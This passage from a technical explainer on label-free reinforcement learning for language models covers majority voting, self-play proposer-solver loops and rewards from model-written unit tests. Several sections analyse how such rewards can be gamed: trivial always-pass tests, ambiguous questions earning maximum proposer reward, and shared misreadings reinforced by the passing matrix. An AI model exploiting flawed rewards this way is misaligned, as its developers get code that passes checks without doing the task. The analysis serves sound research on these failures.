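Short trials can't establish that a method is safe. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on votes collapsed after 20 to about 1,000 steps, depending on the settings, and the early part of a run can look as good as training on correct answers. A developer with no held-out answers can reduce the risk by training on a small set of problems or on problems where the initial votes strongly agree. Taking the votes once from the base model and keeping them fixed also helps. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable and worked about as well as updating the votes, which suggests that the model's labels didn't get much better as it improved.

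These precautions mainly protect against dramatic collapse. A policy that settles on wrong answers can still give different answers to different problems, at normal length and in normal prose, so a developer needs at least a few correct answers from an outside source to notice the errors.

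## Letting the model set its own problems

Votes and self-judging can replace the answer key, but the methods so far still train on problems that people wrote. A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful as the model improves, because under GRPO the model learns nothing from a problem once all its attempts succeed. Self-play replaces the fixed set by having the model write problems as the proposer and try to answer them as the solver.

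### What the proposer earns

The solver earns 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, as before. The proposer needs a different reward, because it could write "2 + 2" forever if it were rewarded for the solver's successes, or nonsense if it were rewarded for the solver's failures. Most systems let the solver attempt each new problem several times and base the proposer's reward on the share of attempts that succeed, $p$. Problems with $p$ somewhere between 0 and 1 earn the highest rewards.

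This preference for problems of medium difficulty follows from GRPO's update rule, which gives a learning signal only when a group contains both correct and wrong attempts. With eight attempts, that happens 99% of the time if the solver's success rate is 50%, 57% of the time at 10%, and 8% of the time at 1%. A pass-or-fail result is also most informative at a 50% success rate. As the solver improves, problems it used to solve half the time become easy and bring the proposer less reward, so training pushes the proposer towards harder ones.

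The exact formula varies. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, pay the proposer $1-p$, or nothing if all attempts succeed or all fail. The reward that Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, chose is $1-2\left|p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$, which peaks at 50%. A bell-shaped reward from Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, peaks at the same point but is more generous around it:

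$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p)-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

| Share of attempts that succeed | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | none | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

(R-Zero has no value at 0% because its $p$ is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer.)

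Zhao and colleagues' formula gives a problem a higher reward the less often the solver succeeds, although they say that moderately difficult problems get the highest reward. In practice, the rewards are closer to their description, because a problem that the solver rarely gets right often produces no successes in a small sample, and the reward is then zero. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$. With eight attempts, this peaks at a success rate of about 26%.

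A problem's medium difficulty is only a proxy for how much the solver can learn from it. For example, a solver asked to guess the results of fair coin flips will be right about 50% of the time, but no amount of training will improve its guesses.

### Absolute Zero: a Python interpreter settles the answers

Zhao and colleagues rule out coin flips by using only problems that a Python interpreter, a program that runs code in the Python language, can check. One round works as follows:

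1. The proposer sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a new short program, together with an input for it.
2. The interpreter runs the program twice. The problem is valid only if the program runs without errors, gives the same output both times and avoids a list of risky software packages.
3. The solver sees part of the combination of program, input and output, and has to supply the rest.
4. The interpreter checks the answer.
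5. An update trains one set of weights in both roles, scoring each attempt against others in the same role and on the same type of problem.

Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and drops any result above 10. Given [3, 4, 7], it returns [6, 8]. The solver may be given the program and the input and have to predict the output. It may instead be given the program and the output and have to find an input that produces that output. The answer [3, 4] would also be correct, because the interpreter runs the program on the solver's answer and gets [6, 8]. Or the solver may be given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and have to write a program that also works on hidden examples.

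The loop began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% although it had practised only on programs.

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that this beats similar models trained on tens of thousands of curated problems. Whether it does depends on the starting model:

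| Starting model | Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its own | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated programming problems | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Its own | 50.4% |

Self-play improved Llama 3.1-8B by 3.2 points, while training on curated mathematics problems improved it by 4.5. Larger Coder models gained more from self-play, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

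All these scores come from one attempt per problem, so part of the gain may be greater reliability. Some of the rise in mathematics scores probably came from ability the Coder model already had. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, without self-play, scores 37.0% on the same mathematics tests.

"Zero data" is also a more accurate description of the training problems than of the whole system. People designed the three problem types, the validity checks and the prompts, and the Python interpreter supplies every correct output.

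### R-Zero: majority votes settle the answers

R-Zero does without the interpreter. Huang and colleagues start with two copies of one base model and train them in turn:

1. The proposer writes mathematics questions, and a frozen copy of the solver answers each one ten times. GRPO rewards the proposer by the formula above, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label.
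3. The researchers keep a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. GRPO trains the solver on the remaining questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the label.
5. The next round starts from the improved solver.

The first version of *R-Zero* gives average mathematics scores after each round, and scores for a solver trained on questions from an untrained proposer.

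| Model | Base | Untrained proposer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6% | 44.4% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2% | 51.9% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 54.7% |

At least three-quarters of each model's gain came in the first round. For the larger model, questions from the untrained proposer produced about half of the total gain.

The abstract also reports a gain of 7.54 points on general reasoning for the smaller model, but that average includes mathematics. In a later version of the paper, the gain on the three general tests alone is 4.81 points. The figure is lower mainly because the base model's score on one of those tests, MMLU-Pro, is 50.6% in the later version, up from 37.4% in the first. So some of the original improvement was an artefact of how the researchers had measured the base model.

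The labels got worse as the questions got harder. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as judged by a GPT-4-class model. The design makes this hard to avoid because a vote is most reliable when nearly all the attempts agree, but the proposer gets the highest reward when only half of them do, and the filter discards any question on which more than seven agree. An ambiguous question with two plausible readings can therefore get the maximum reward.

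The filter's lower limit removes many bad questions. When Huang and colleagues turned the filter off, the smaller model's general reasoning score fell from 31.2% to 26.7%, while its mathematics score fell by less than two points.

Python's exact answers gave no clear advantage in a direct comparison. Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on their four models, and R-Zero scored between 1 and 3.5 points higher in mathematics on each. Absolute Zero practises on programs and R-Zero on mathematics questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier.

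### Why self-play stalls

R-Zero's improvement did not last. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round and then declined, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before its score dropped sharply. Larger models kept improving for longer with R-Zero, unlike in He and colleagues' experiments with votes on a fixed set of problems.

A self-training loop can fail even when its labels are correct. In *CS224R Final Report*, a student project at Stanford University, a proposer wrote Countdown puzzles and a program checked the solutions exactly. The solver's accuracy still fell steadily during training, to 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training on a fixed set. The proposer had ended up producing a single hard kind of puzzle because the bonus for variety was too weak to prevent it. This is one small course project, but it shows a proposer failing while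 the verifier works, whereas the R-Zero results can't separate the two kinds of failure.

Huang and colleagues' tests also suggest that variety matters. Without the penalty for similar questions, the smaller model scored 45.8% in mathematics after training instead of 49.1%, so it lost half its gain. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attribute the stall to the model's mistakes reinforcing themselves from one round to the next, and to its problems drifting towards familiar topics because its knowledge doesn't grow.

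### The closed-loop objection

Better penalties might keep a loop running for longer, but if nothing enters it from outside, the model still can't learn a fact that is neither in its weights nor a consequence of its environment's rules. Liu and colleagues add that a proposer can't surprise a solver that has the same knowledge, and that errors in invented questions and answers accumulate as the model trains on them.

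The objection is correct about facts. A model that doesn't know a compound's boiling point can't learn it by voting on its own guesses, and the rules of Python don't determine it either.

It applies much less to skills. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned to play Go at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself. In principle the rules determine the best move in every position, but finding good moves took an enormous amount of computation, and training stored the results in the network's weights. Absolute Zero can work in the same way, since the solver learns from the interpreter's checks about consequences of Python's rules that it hadn't worked out. This defence is weaker for R-Zero, because no rule decides whether an answer is right, so the loop can only reinforce what the model already gets right more often than wrong.

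### Documents, human examples and a stronger model

In SPICE, Liu and colleagues give the proposer a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents, and it writes a question whose answer the passage contains. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. People wrote the documents but did not write any questions or labels for them.

Over 640 training steps, average scores on mathematics and general reasoning rose for all four models:

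| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7% | 25.2% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5% | 32.4% |

These gains were larger than those of Absolute Zero, R-Zero and a version in which a fixed 32-billion-parameter model set the questions. To check that both roles had improved, the researchers paired later copies of each role with an early copy of the other. An early solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% when later proposers set the questions, while the success rate on an early proposer's questions rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers.

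It is less clear how many new facts the solver learns this way. If it has no idea of the answer to an open question, all eight attempts fail, so GRPO provides no training signal and the proposer gets almost no reward. Multiple-choice questions can avoid this, because a solver guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time. That is enough for GRPO to reinforce the right option, and it gives the proposer a reward of about 0.82. But the model itself extracts the "correct" answer from the passage, so if it misreads the passage, the label is wrong.

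*Dr. Zero* (2026) replaces the fixed collection with a search tool. Its proposer writes questions that take varying numbers of searches to answer, and the solver learns to search for the answers. The model can then find new facts while it works, whether or not training stores them in its weights.

Yu and colleagues instead extend R-Zero with human-written problems. Their system, R-Few, includes zero to five human examples in each prompt to the proposer, drawn from 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions with answers collected from the web. The solver trains on these human questions as well as the proposer's, mainly those of medium difficulty in both cases. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

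| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| SPICE | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| All of WebInstruct, no self-play | 54.3% | 56.0% |

With the larger model, R-Few slightly outperformed training on the whole collection. With the smaller one it was 3.6 points behind, and SPICE did better without any human-written questions. (Yu and colleagues took the SPICE and Absolute Zero scores from Liu and colleagues' paper, so small differences from those rows mean little.)

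The "minimal" supervision, 5% of WebInstruct, is still about 11,600 questions with answers, several times more than the 2,000 problems in Yue and colleagues' controlled runs. Because the solver trains directly on these questions, the comparison with the full collection can't show how much of the gain came from steering the proposer.

In *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) bring in help only when the solver is stuck. They use the same kind of Python problems as Absolute Zero, but their proposer also predicts how many of the solver's eight attempts will succeed, and it gets a higher reward the closer its prediction is to the actual number. With this reward alone, the proposer could write trivial problems and always predict eight successes, but the prompt specifies medium difficulty, and in a 200-step run the solver's success rate settled at around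 60%.

If all the attempts fail, a formula determines whether to send the problem to a model with 32 billion parameters, about ten times the size of the one in training. The formula favours problems that the proposer predicted would be hard and that were unfamiliar to the solver. The system sent 157 of 12,800 problems to the larger model. The average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B rose from 21.0% to 32.3%, compared with 28.0% for the same method without the larger model and 22.3% for Absolute Zero.

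Choosing the right problems seems to matter more than the amount of help. The score was 28.4% when the choice was shuffled at random and 27.9% when the setting for outside help was doubled. But these differences come from only a few problems. More than half of the 4.3-point benefit from outside help comes from AMC23, where the score rose from 27.5% to 40.0%, a difference of five problems out of 40.

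Zhang and colleagues call this requesting external data, but it is a weaker answer to the closed-loop objection than that name suggests, because the interpreter already supplies the correct output of every program. The larger model adds a worked solution, as the teacher did in Cai and colleagues' curriculum.

### Training from nothing on the output of programs

All these loops start from a model already trained on a large part of the web, so it is hard to say what self-play itself contributes. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from two small networks with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language in which every string of instructions runs. The learner trains to predict the programs' output one byte at a time.

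They first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. That reward has the coin-flip problem in its purest form, because a program can always make its output harder to predict by adding random bytes. They rewarded programs instead for fitting what the learner was already managing to learn. In round $e$, a program with output $y$ earns

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla L(y;\theta_e),\; P\,(\theta_{e/2}-\theta_e)\right\rangle\right|$$

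The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how training on $y$ would change the learner's weights. The difference $\theta_{e/2}-\theta_e$ is how far the weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far, and $P$ rescales each weight as the training algorithm does. The product is large if the two changes lie along the same line. Output that the learner has mastered gives a gradient near zero, and random output gives one unrelated to the learner's past progress, so both score low. Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several at small scale.

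By round 512, the generator had found a program that produces the Fibonacci sequence (with numbers wrapping round at 256), which random sampling would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average to find. The programs also kept improving as training material. New learners trained on programs from later in the run predicted real text, audio and images better than learners trained on earlier ones.

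The main test was how well the learner predicted real data that neither network had trained on. With more computation, its error fell steadily on text, images, speech, music and other data. The error fell much more slowly when random programs replaced the generator's. Training on text from artificial grammars worked better than self-play for predicting language and code, but worse for images, music and speech. The learner could also pick up a new rule, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input, and its accuracy was nearly perfect after enough of them.

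To explain why this works, and where it stops, the researchers split the prediction error into parts:

$$\text{error} = L_0 + a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,D_c^{-\beta} + c\,D_u^{-\gamma}$$

$L_0$ is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data, and $N$ is the size of the model. $D_u$ is the amount of universal structure the model has been trained on, such as copying, repetition and nesting, which occurs in many kinds of data. $D_c$ is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts about one particular world. Self-play can increase only $D_u$, so more computation can remove the error from missing structure but not the error from missing facts. This is a precise form of the closed-loop objection, but the formula is an assumption that fits the results, and the experiments don't test it separately.

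Real data did influence the experiment slightly, because the researchers used the learner's error on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The models also had fewer than 25 million parameters, far fewer than in any of the other self-play experiments. The university's account, Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, reports that this training helped the model learn faster when it was later trained on real data, which may be the more practical use.

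### Sutton and Javed's case for learning from the world

Synthetic data is training data that a model or simulator produces. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed call it "a big mistake" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep correcting. A model that writes its own problems bases them on its own approximation, so solving them can't reveal where that approximation is wrong.

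They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Sutton considers the term "continual learning" redundant, because people and animals have no separate training phase. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. SEAL, for example, became less accurate on earlier passages as it learned new ones. Sutton considers this problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method.

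The best reply is that synthetic data isn't a mistake, even though facts have to come from the world. Cowsik and colleagues' learner got better at predicting real speech and music without training on any, so a generator much simpler than the world can still teach a model something true about it. They present self-play as a way to prepare a model for real data, and even claim support from Sutton's best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat hand-built knowledge. They think letting a model generate its own training data applies that lesson to data.

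The big world hypothesis also applies less where the environment is exact. A Python interpreter runs the real program and a proof checker applies the rules of logic themselves, so a model can practise against either without learning a simulator's errors. Sutton and Javed's argument applies much better to R-Zero, whose labels the model generates itself, and to any system that has to act in a changing world. They have yet to show that their alternative works at scale. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that learns continually on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

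## Rewards from unit tests the model writes

Absolute Zero could use a Python interpreter to check answers because each of its problems came from a program that the interpreter could run. Most programming tasks start instead from a description in ordinary language. An interpreter can run a proposed solution to such a task, but it can't tell whether the solution matches the description. Unit tests check the solution by running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with an expected output. People usually supply the tests for RLVR, but several groups have now trained models to write them.

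### What running the code settles

A model that grades a program by reading it has to work out both what the program does and what it should do, and it can get either wrong. If the model writes a unit test instead, running the program shows what it does on the test's input. The model still has to work out the correct output, but for a small input this is often much easier than solving the whole problem. For example, someone who can't write a sorting program can still put three numbers in order. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for training models to write tests.

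Models still get many expected outputs wrong. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote valid tests only 19% to 36% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Other tests are valid but trivial, such as one that passes no matter what the program does. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) adds that a model's tests can miss the same cases its solutions miss.

Even a set of mostly wrong tests can sometimes identify the right solution. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct solution passes every valid test and no invalid one. Let $p_u$ be the share of tests that are valid, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong solution passes a valid test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes an invalid one. A correct solution's average lead over a wrong one, per test, is then

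$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

Suppose only 30% of the tests are valid, and wrong solutions pass 40% of the valid tests and 10% of the invalid ones. The correct solution's lead is 0.18 − 0.07 = 0.11, so with enough tests it will almost certainly pass more of them than a wrong solution does. If wrong solutions pass 30% of the invalid tests instead, the lead becomes 0.18 − 0.21 = −0.03, and adding tests makes a wrong solution more likely to be chosen.

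The lead is usually positive because an invalid test and a wrong program seldom contain the same error. If the right answer is 15 and a test expects 17, most wrong programs will fail it too. Yes-or-no problems are riskier because they have only one wrong answer, so a wrong program is more likely to pass an invalid test. Ambiguous problems are also risky because the model may misread them in the same way when writing the solution and the test. The calculation assumes that errors in the programs and tests are independent, which isn't guaranteed when one model writes both.

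### The passing matrix

To use such tests in training, a developer samples several solutions and several tests for the same problem and runs every solution on every test. The results form a passing matrix, with a row for each solution and a column for each test.

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list. Solutions A, B and C sort the list from largest to smallest and return the second item without removing duplicates. Solutions D and E are correct. The model also writes four tests, and tests 2 and 3 contain the same mistake as A, B and C.

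| Solution | Test 1: [3, 8, 5] → 5 | Test 2: [8, 8, 5] → 8 | Test 3: [7, 7, 7, 2] → 7 | Test 4: [4, 4, 1] → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| B | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| C | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| D | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| E | pass | fail | fail | pass |

A simple scoring rule groups solutions with identical rows and multiplies each group's size by the number of tests its solutions pass. The first group scores 3 × 3 = 9 and the second 2 × 2 = 4, so A, B and C get a reward of 1 and the correct solutions get 0. GRPO normalizes these rewards to +0.82 and −1.22, so the update makes the misreading more common.

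The rule resembles majority voting, but it can select a minority answer if the tests are good. If tests 2 and 3 had the right expected outputs, A, B and C would pass only test 1 and score 3, while D and E would pass all four tests and score 8. The method therefore depends on how well the model writes tests, and researchers have tried to train that skill along with coding.

### CURE and UTRL: training the tester against ground truth

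Wang and colleagues' method, CURE, trains one model to write both solutions and unit tests. It uses 4,500 competition problems that come with ground-truth tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests. A solution's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes, so the model's own tests don't affect the coding reward.

The ground-truth tests also show which solutions are correct, and CURE uses this to grade the model's tests:

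- If every correct solution passes a test, the test earns a point for each wrong solution that fails it.
- If any correct solution fails the test, it loses a point for each wrong solution that passes it.

In the example above, test 4 would earn +3, tests 2 and 3 would earn −3 each, and test 1 would earn 0 because it doesn't separate the groups. The zero matters because rewarding every test that all the correct solutions pass encourages trivial tests. When Wang and colleagues tried this simpler reward, wrong solutions passed 42.2% of the valid tests, compared with 36.5% under CURE's reward.

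Training the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct raised the share of their tests that were valid by 37.8 points and their single-attempt coding accuracy by 5.3 points, averaged over both models and five benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 9 points when each model wrote 16 solutions and submitted the one that passed the most tests the model had written.

Wang and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model using only rewards from tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model, which had been trained with CURE. After 150 steps, the larger model had improved comparably to one trained with ground-truth tests. The method still depended on people's labels at an earlier stage, because the smaller model had learned to write tests from ground-truth tests, although Wang and colleagues describe it as reinforcement learning without labels.

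*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, which trains a test writer and a code writer as opponents. Both are copies of Qwen3-4B, trained in turn. UTRL needs no ground-truth tests, but it needs a correct solution to every problem. The researchers used 15,249 problems that had one.

UTRL first discards every test that the correct solution fails, so that the tester isn't rewarded for invalid tests. The tester's main reward is the share of the coder's solutions that fail at least one remaining test. If four of six solutions do, this reward is 4/6, or 0.67. The tester also earns a reward for the share of its tests that are valid, with a minimum number of tests so that it can't get the full reward for a single easy one. The coder's reward is the share of the valid tests that its solution passes.

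The trained coder solved 15.3% of 945 competition problems at the first attempt, compared with 15.9% for the same model trained on ground-truth tests. When trained on tests from GPT-4o, the model solved less than 12%. But UTRL still relies on ground truth, in the form of correct solutions instead of tests. A correct solution provides at least as much information as a set of tests, since anyone can run it on a new input to get the expected output.

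The contest also stalled. The tester's main reward levelled off at 0.626 in the first round, fell to 0.375 once the coder had trained against the tests, and recovered only to 0.447 in the second round. A third round brought no notable gain. Lee and colleagues expect a larger tester to keep improving for longer, but they didn't train one for further rounds.

Another way to avoid wrong expected outputs is to generate only test inputs. In *ACE* (2026), an adversary generates these inputs, and the training signal comes from how the solutions behave when run on them. This can expose crashes, but not wrong answers from programs that run without errors. *ACE* also keeps ground-truth tests in its training process.

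### ZeroCoder: no ground-truth tests or solutions

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes both kinds of ground truth and keeps only the human-written problem descriptions. One model writes the solutions and the tests, and every reward comes from the passing matrix.

They first discard problems whose matrices contain too little information. Before training, the model writes solutions and tests for 5,000 problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems, and the researchers calculate the rank of each problem's matrix. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a sum of multiples of the others. If every solution passes every test, the rank is 1, and if every solution fails every test, it is 0. The example matrix has two kinds of row and a rank of 2.

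Fan and colleagues kept only problems with a rank of at least 2, which left between 990 and 1,396 of the 5,000, depending on the model. A minimum of 4 left fewer than 430 and gave worse results, probably because the model overfitted to so few problems. The filter measures variety, not correctness, so it would keep the example in which most solutions share a misreading. It also drops problems on which some solutions pass every test and the rest pass none, although these could have trained the coder.

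During training, the model writes eight solutions and eight sets of tests per problem. A rule called a selector then picks the solutions that are probably correct. Fan and colleagues tried three kinds:

- MaxPass picks the solutions that pass the most tests.
- CodeT groups solutions with identical rows and picks the group with the strongest agreement.
- B4 considers different ways to divide the solutions and tests into right and wrong, and picks the division that best explains the matrix. It starts from assumptions such as that wrong solutions rarely pass wrong tests.

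*BACE* (2026) uses reasoning similar to B4's, and gives every solution and every test its own probability of being right.

The coder earns 1 for each solution the selector picks and 0 for the others. To grade the tests, ZeroCoder draws one of the picked solutions at random and uses it as a stand-in for a correct program. Each test's reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{agreement}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{mutation}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

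The agreement part is 1 if the stand-in passes the test and 0 otherwise. The format part is −1 if the test can't run. The mutation part measures whether the test can detect small mistakes. Its weight $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training, so that the tester first learns to write valid tests and then more demanding ones.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, software makes small changes to a program and checks whether the tests detect them. Each altered program is a mutant, and a test "kills" the mutants that fail it. An older measure, code coverage, counts the lines that run during the tests. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) note in *RM -RF* that coverage alone is a poor guide to whether tests find real bugs, because a test can run a line without checking what the line does.

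A correct solution to the example task can be a single line that removes duplicates, sorts the list and takes the second value from the top. Any test that calls it has 100% coverage. Three possible mutants show the difference between tests:

| Test | Mutant takes the largest value | Mutant takes the third-largest value | Mutant keeps duplicates | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 8, 5] → 5 | killed | killed | survives | 2/3 |
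| [4, 4, 1] → 1 | killed | killed (error) | killed | 3/3 |
| Always passes | survives | survives | survives | 0 |

If this solution is the stand-in, all three tests earn 1 for agreement. Their total rewards are 1.67, 2 and 1 at the start of training and 2, 2.5 and 1 by the end, so the tester gains more and more from writing the duplicate test.

Read literally, Fan and colleagues' formula would also give the full mutation reward to an impossible test, such as one that expects 100 from the list [3, 8, 5], because every mutant fails it. Their software presumably excludes such tests, because the smallest base model's tests got a mutation score of only 3% on LiveCodeBench even though more than 80% of them were wrong.

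The best version of ZeroCoder raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average coding score from 34.7% to 42.2%. Without the mutation reward, the score reached only 35.3%. However, mutation testing only checks whether tests distinguish the stand-in from slightly different programs. If the stand-in is solution A from the example, the tests based on the misreading get the agreement reward and the correct duplicate test doesn't, so the coder and the tester reinforce the same mistake.

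### How close ZeroCoder comes to full supervision

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The scores are averages over programming benchmarks with one attempt per problem, and the gains are relative to the untrained model.

| Training | Coding score | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | |
| Coder only, tests written once by the base model | 31.1% | −10.4% |
| Coder only, new tests during training | 32.9% | −5.2% |
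| ZeroCoder without labels, best selector | 39.8% | +14.5% |
| ZeroCoder without labels, other selectors | 35.1% to 36.3% | about +1% to +5% |
| ZeroCoder with ten labelled problems | 42.2% | +21.6% |
| Ground-truth solutions and tests | 43.2% | about +24% |

The 14.5% gain amounts to about five percentage points, and it comes from the best of four selectors (B4 appears with two different settings). The other three gave much smaller gains, and a developer with no labelled problems could not reliably tell which selector to choose.

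Fan and colleagues attribute the losses in the coder-only runs to not training the tester. That may be part of the reason, but those runs also had no selector, and a solution earned a reward only if it passed every test, including the invalid ones. On LiveCodeBench, 84.4% of the base model's tests were valid. If errors were independent, all eight tests in a set would be valid only about a quarter of the time at that rate, so most correct solutions would have received no reward.

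Three of the six scores in the average that nearly matched full supervision come from APPS, the source of the training problems. These three account for about two-thirds of the gain with ten labelled problems. On easy APPS problems, the score rose from 60% to 75%, a gain of nine problems out of 60. Scores also rose outside APPS, from 15.1% to 23.5% on LiveCodeBench. Two other models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, came similarly close to their fully supervised versions, and the larger one scored slightly higher than its own.

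ZeroCoder's runs all lasted only 150 steps. Some of He and colleagues' majority-vote runs collapsed later than that, so ZeroCoder's results can't show whether running the code prevents collapse or only delays it. The results also don't include pass@k, so part of the gain may be sharpening.

Checking solutions this way took 84% of the time in each step, with 48% spent running the solutions and tests and 36% spent creating and running the mutants. The weight updates took only 9%. Running the checks in parallel on many machines would shorten the training but not reduce the total computation.

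### Selector drift and ten labelled problems

Each selector depends on assumptions about the model. MaxPass needs mostly reliable tests, and CodeT needs enough correct solutions to form a group. Training changes the quality of the solutions and tests, so a selector that suits the model at the start may suit it less well later. Fan and colleagues call this selector drift. To track it, they measured the share of selected solutions that failed the official tests on 300 training problems. With fixed selectors, this share fluctuated and sometimes rose during training.

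Their repair adjusts B4 with ten problems that have known solutions and tests:

1. Before each training step, the current model writes solutions and tests for the ten problems.
2. B4 picks solutions under each of 80 combinations of its two settings.
3. The combination whose picks pass the real tests most often determines the rewards for that step.

This took only 2% of the training time. Ten problems allow only 11 possible scores, so many of the 80 combinations must tie. The labels can rule out bad settings but can't identify the best one precisely. Ten labelled problems still seem to be enough, since sets of 50 and 100 worked about equally well.

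The ten problems also provided some correct rewards directly. To separate the effect of these rewards from the effect of adjusting the selector, the fixed selectors received the same ten problems for rewards only. The models with fixed selectors scored between 35.0% and 37.4%, compared with 42.2% for the one with the adjustable selector. The adjustable selector also did best on the other two models, which is good evidence that adjusting it helps.

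The size of the benefit is less certain. The selector setting that reached 39.8% with no labels reached only 37.1% with ten labels. A few correct rewards shouldn't make a model worse, so differences of two or three points between runs may be mostly chance, and the 14.5% gain without labels could be partly chance too.

Even if the exact figures change, ten labelled problems are far fewer than the thousands used for CURE and UTRL. The ten problems play a similar role to the small held-out set that can reveal collapse under majority voting.

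### What tests leave out

Even a perfect set of tests would check only the behaviour its writer thought to check. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test that checks only the returned list will accept a program that sorts the original in place. If a model writes the test by copying that program's behaviour, the test may even require the mistake. A test can also be too strict. If two items tie and the task allows either order, a test that expects one order will reject a correct program that returns the other.

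Problem descriptions also omit details. *ZeroCoder* describes a task to pack consecutive duplicates of a list into sublists. After training, the tester added a check that an empty list should return an empty list. Fan and colleagues present this as a better test, and most programmers would probably agree, but the task as they state it doesn't mention empty lists. A program that reports an error for an empty list would fail because of a convention the model chose. If the earlier example task had asked for the "second-largest value" without the word "distinct", either group of solutions could have been right. The passing matrix would still have favored one group, though only the person who set the task would know which meaning they intended.

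The matrix doesn't measure readability. A clear ten-line program and a tangled 300-line one earn the same reward if they pass the same tests, although the second will take far more work to maintain. Other software can measure length or complexity, but a pass-or-fail test of the output doesn't capture whether a colleague could understand the code.

Security is also difficult to test, because ordinary tests use the inputs that a program is likely to receive, while an attacker looks for inputs that nobody expected. For example, a login function that inserts whatever a user types directly into a database command may work for every normal name and password, but someone who types a fragment of a command could get in without a password. A unit test can check for this attack if its writer thinks of it. But if all of the model's solutions have the weakness, they will all fail the test, and ZeroCoder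 will treat the test as wrong. The tester then loses the agreement reward even though it found a real flaw.

These limits matter more for everyday software than for competition problems, which usually define their inputs and outputs exactly. Most of the evidence for CURE, UTRL and ZeroCoder comes from short, self-contained problems, where passing a thorough set of tests is nearly all the code has to do. In a larger project, much of what the code must do is recorded only in the existing code, its tests and its change history.

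## Making repair tasks out of whole code repositories

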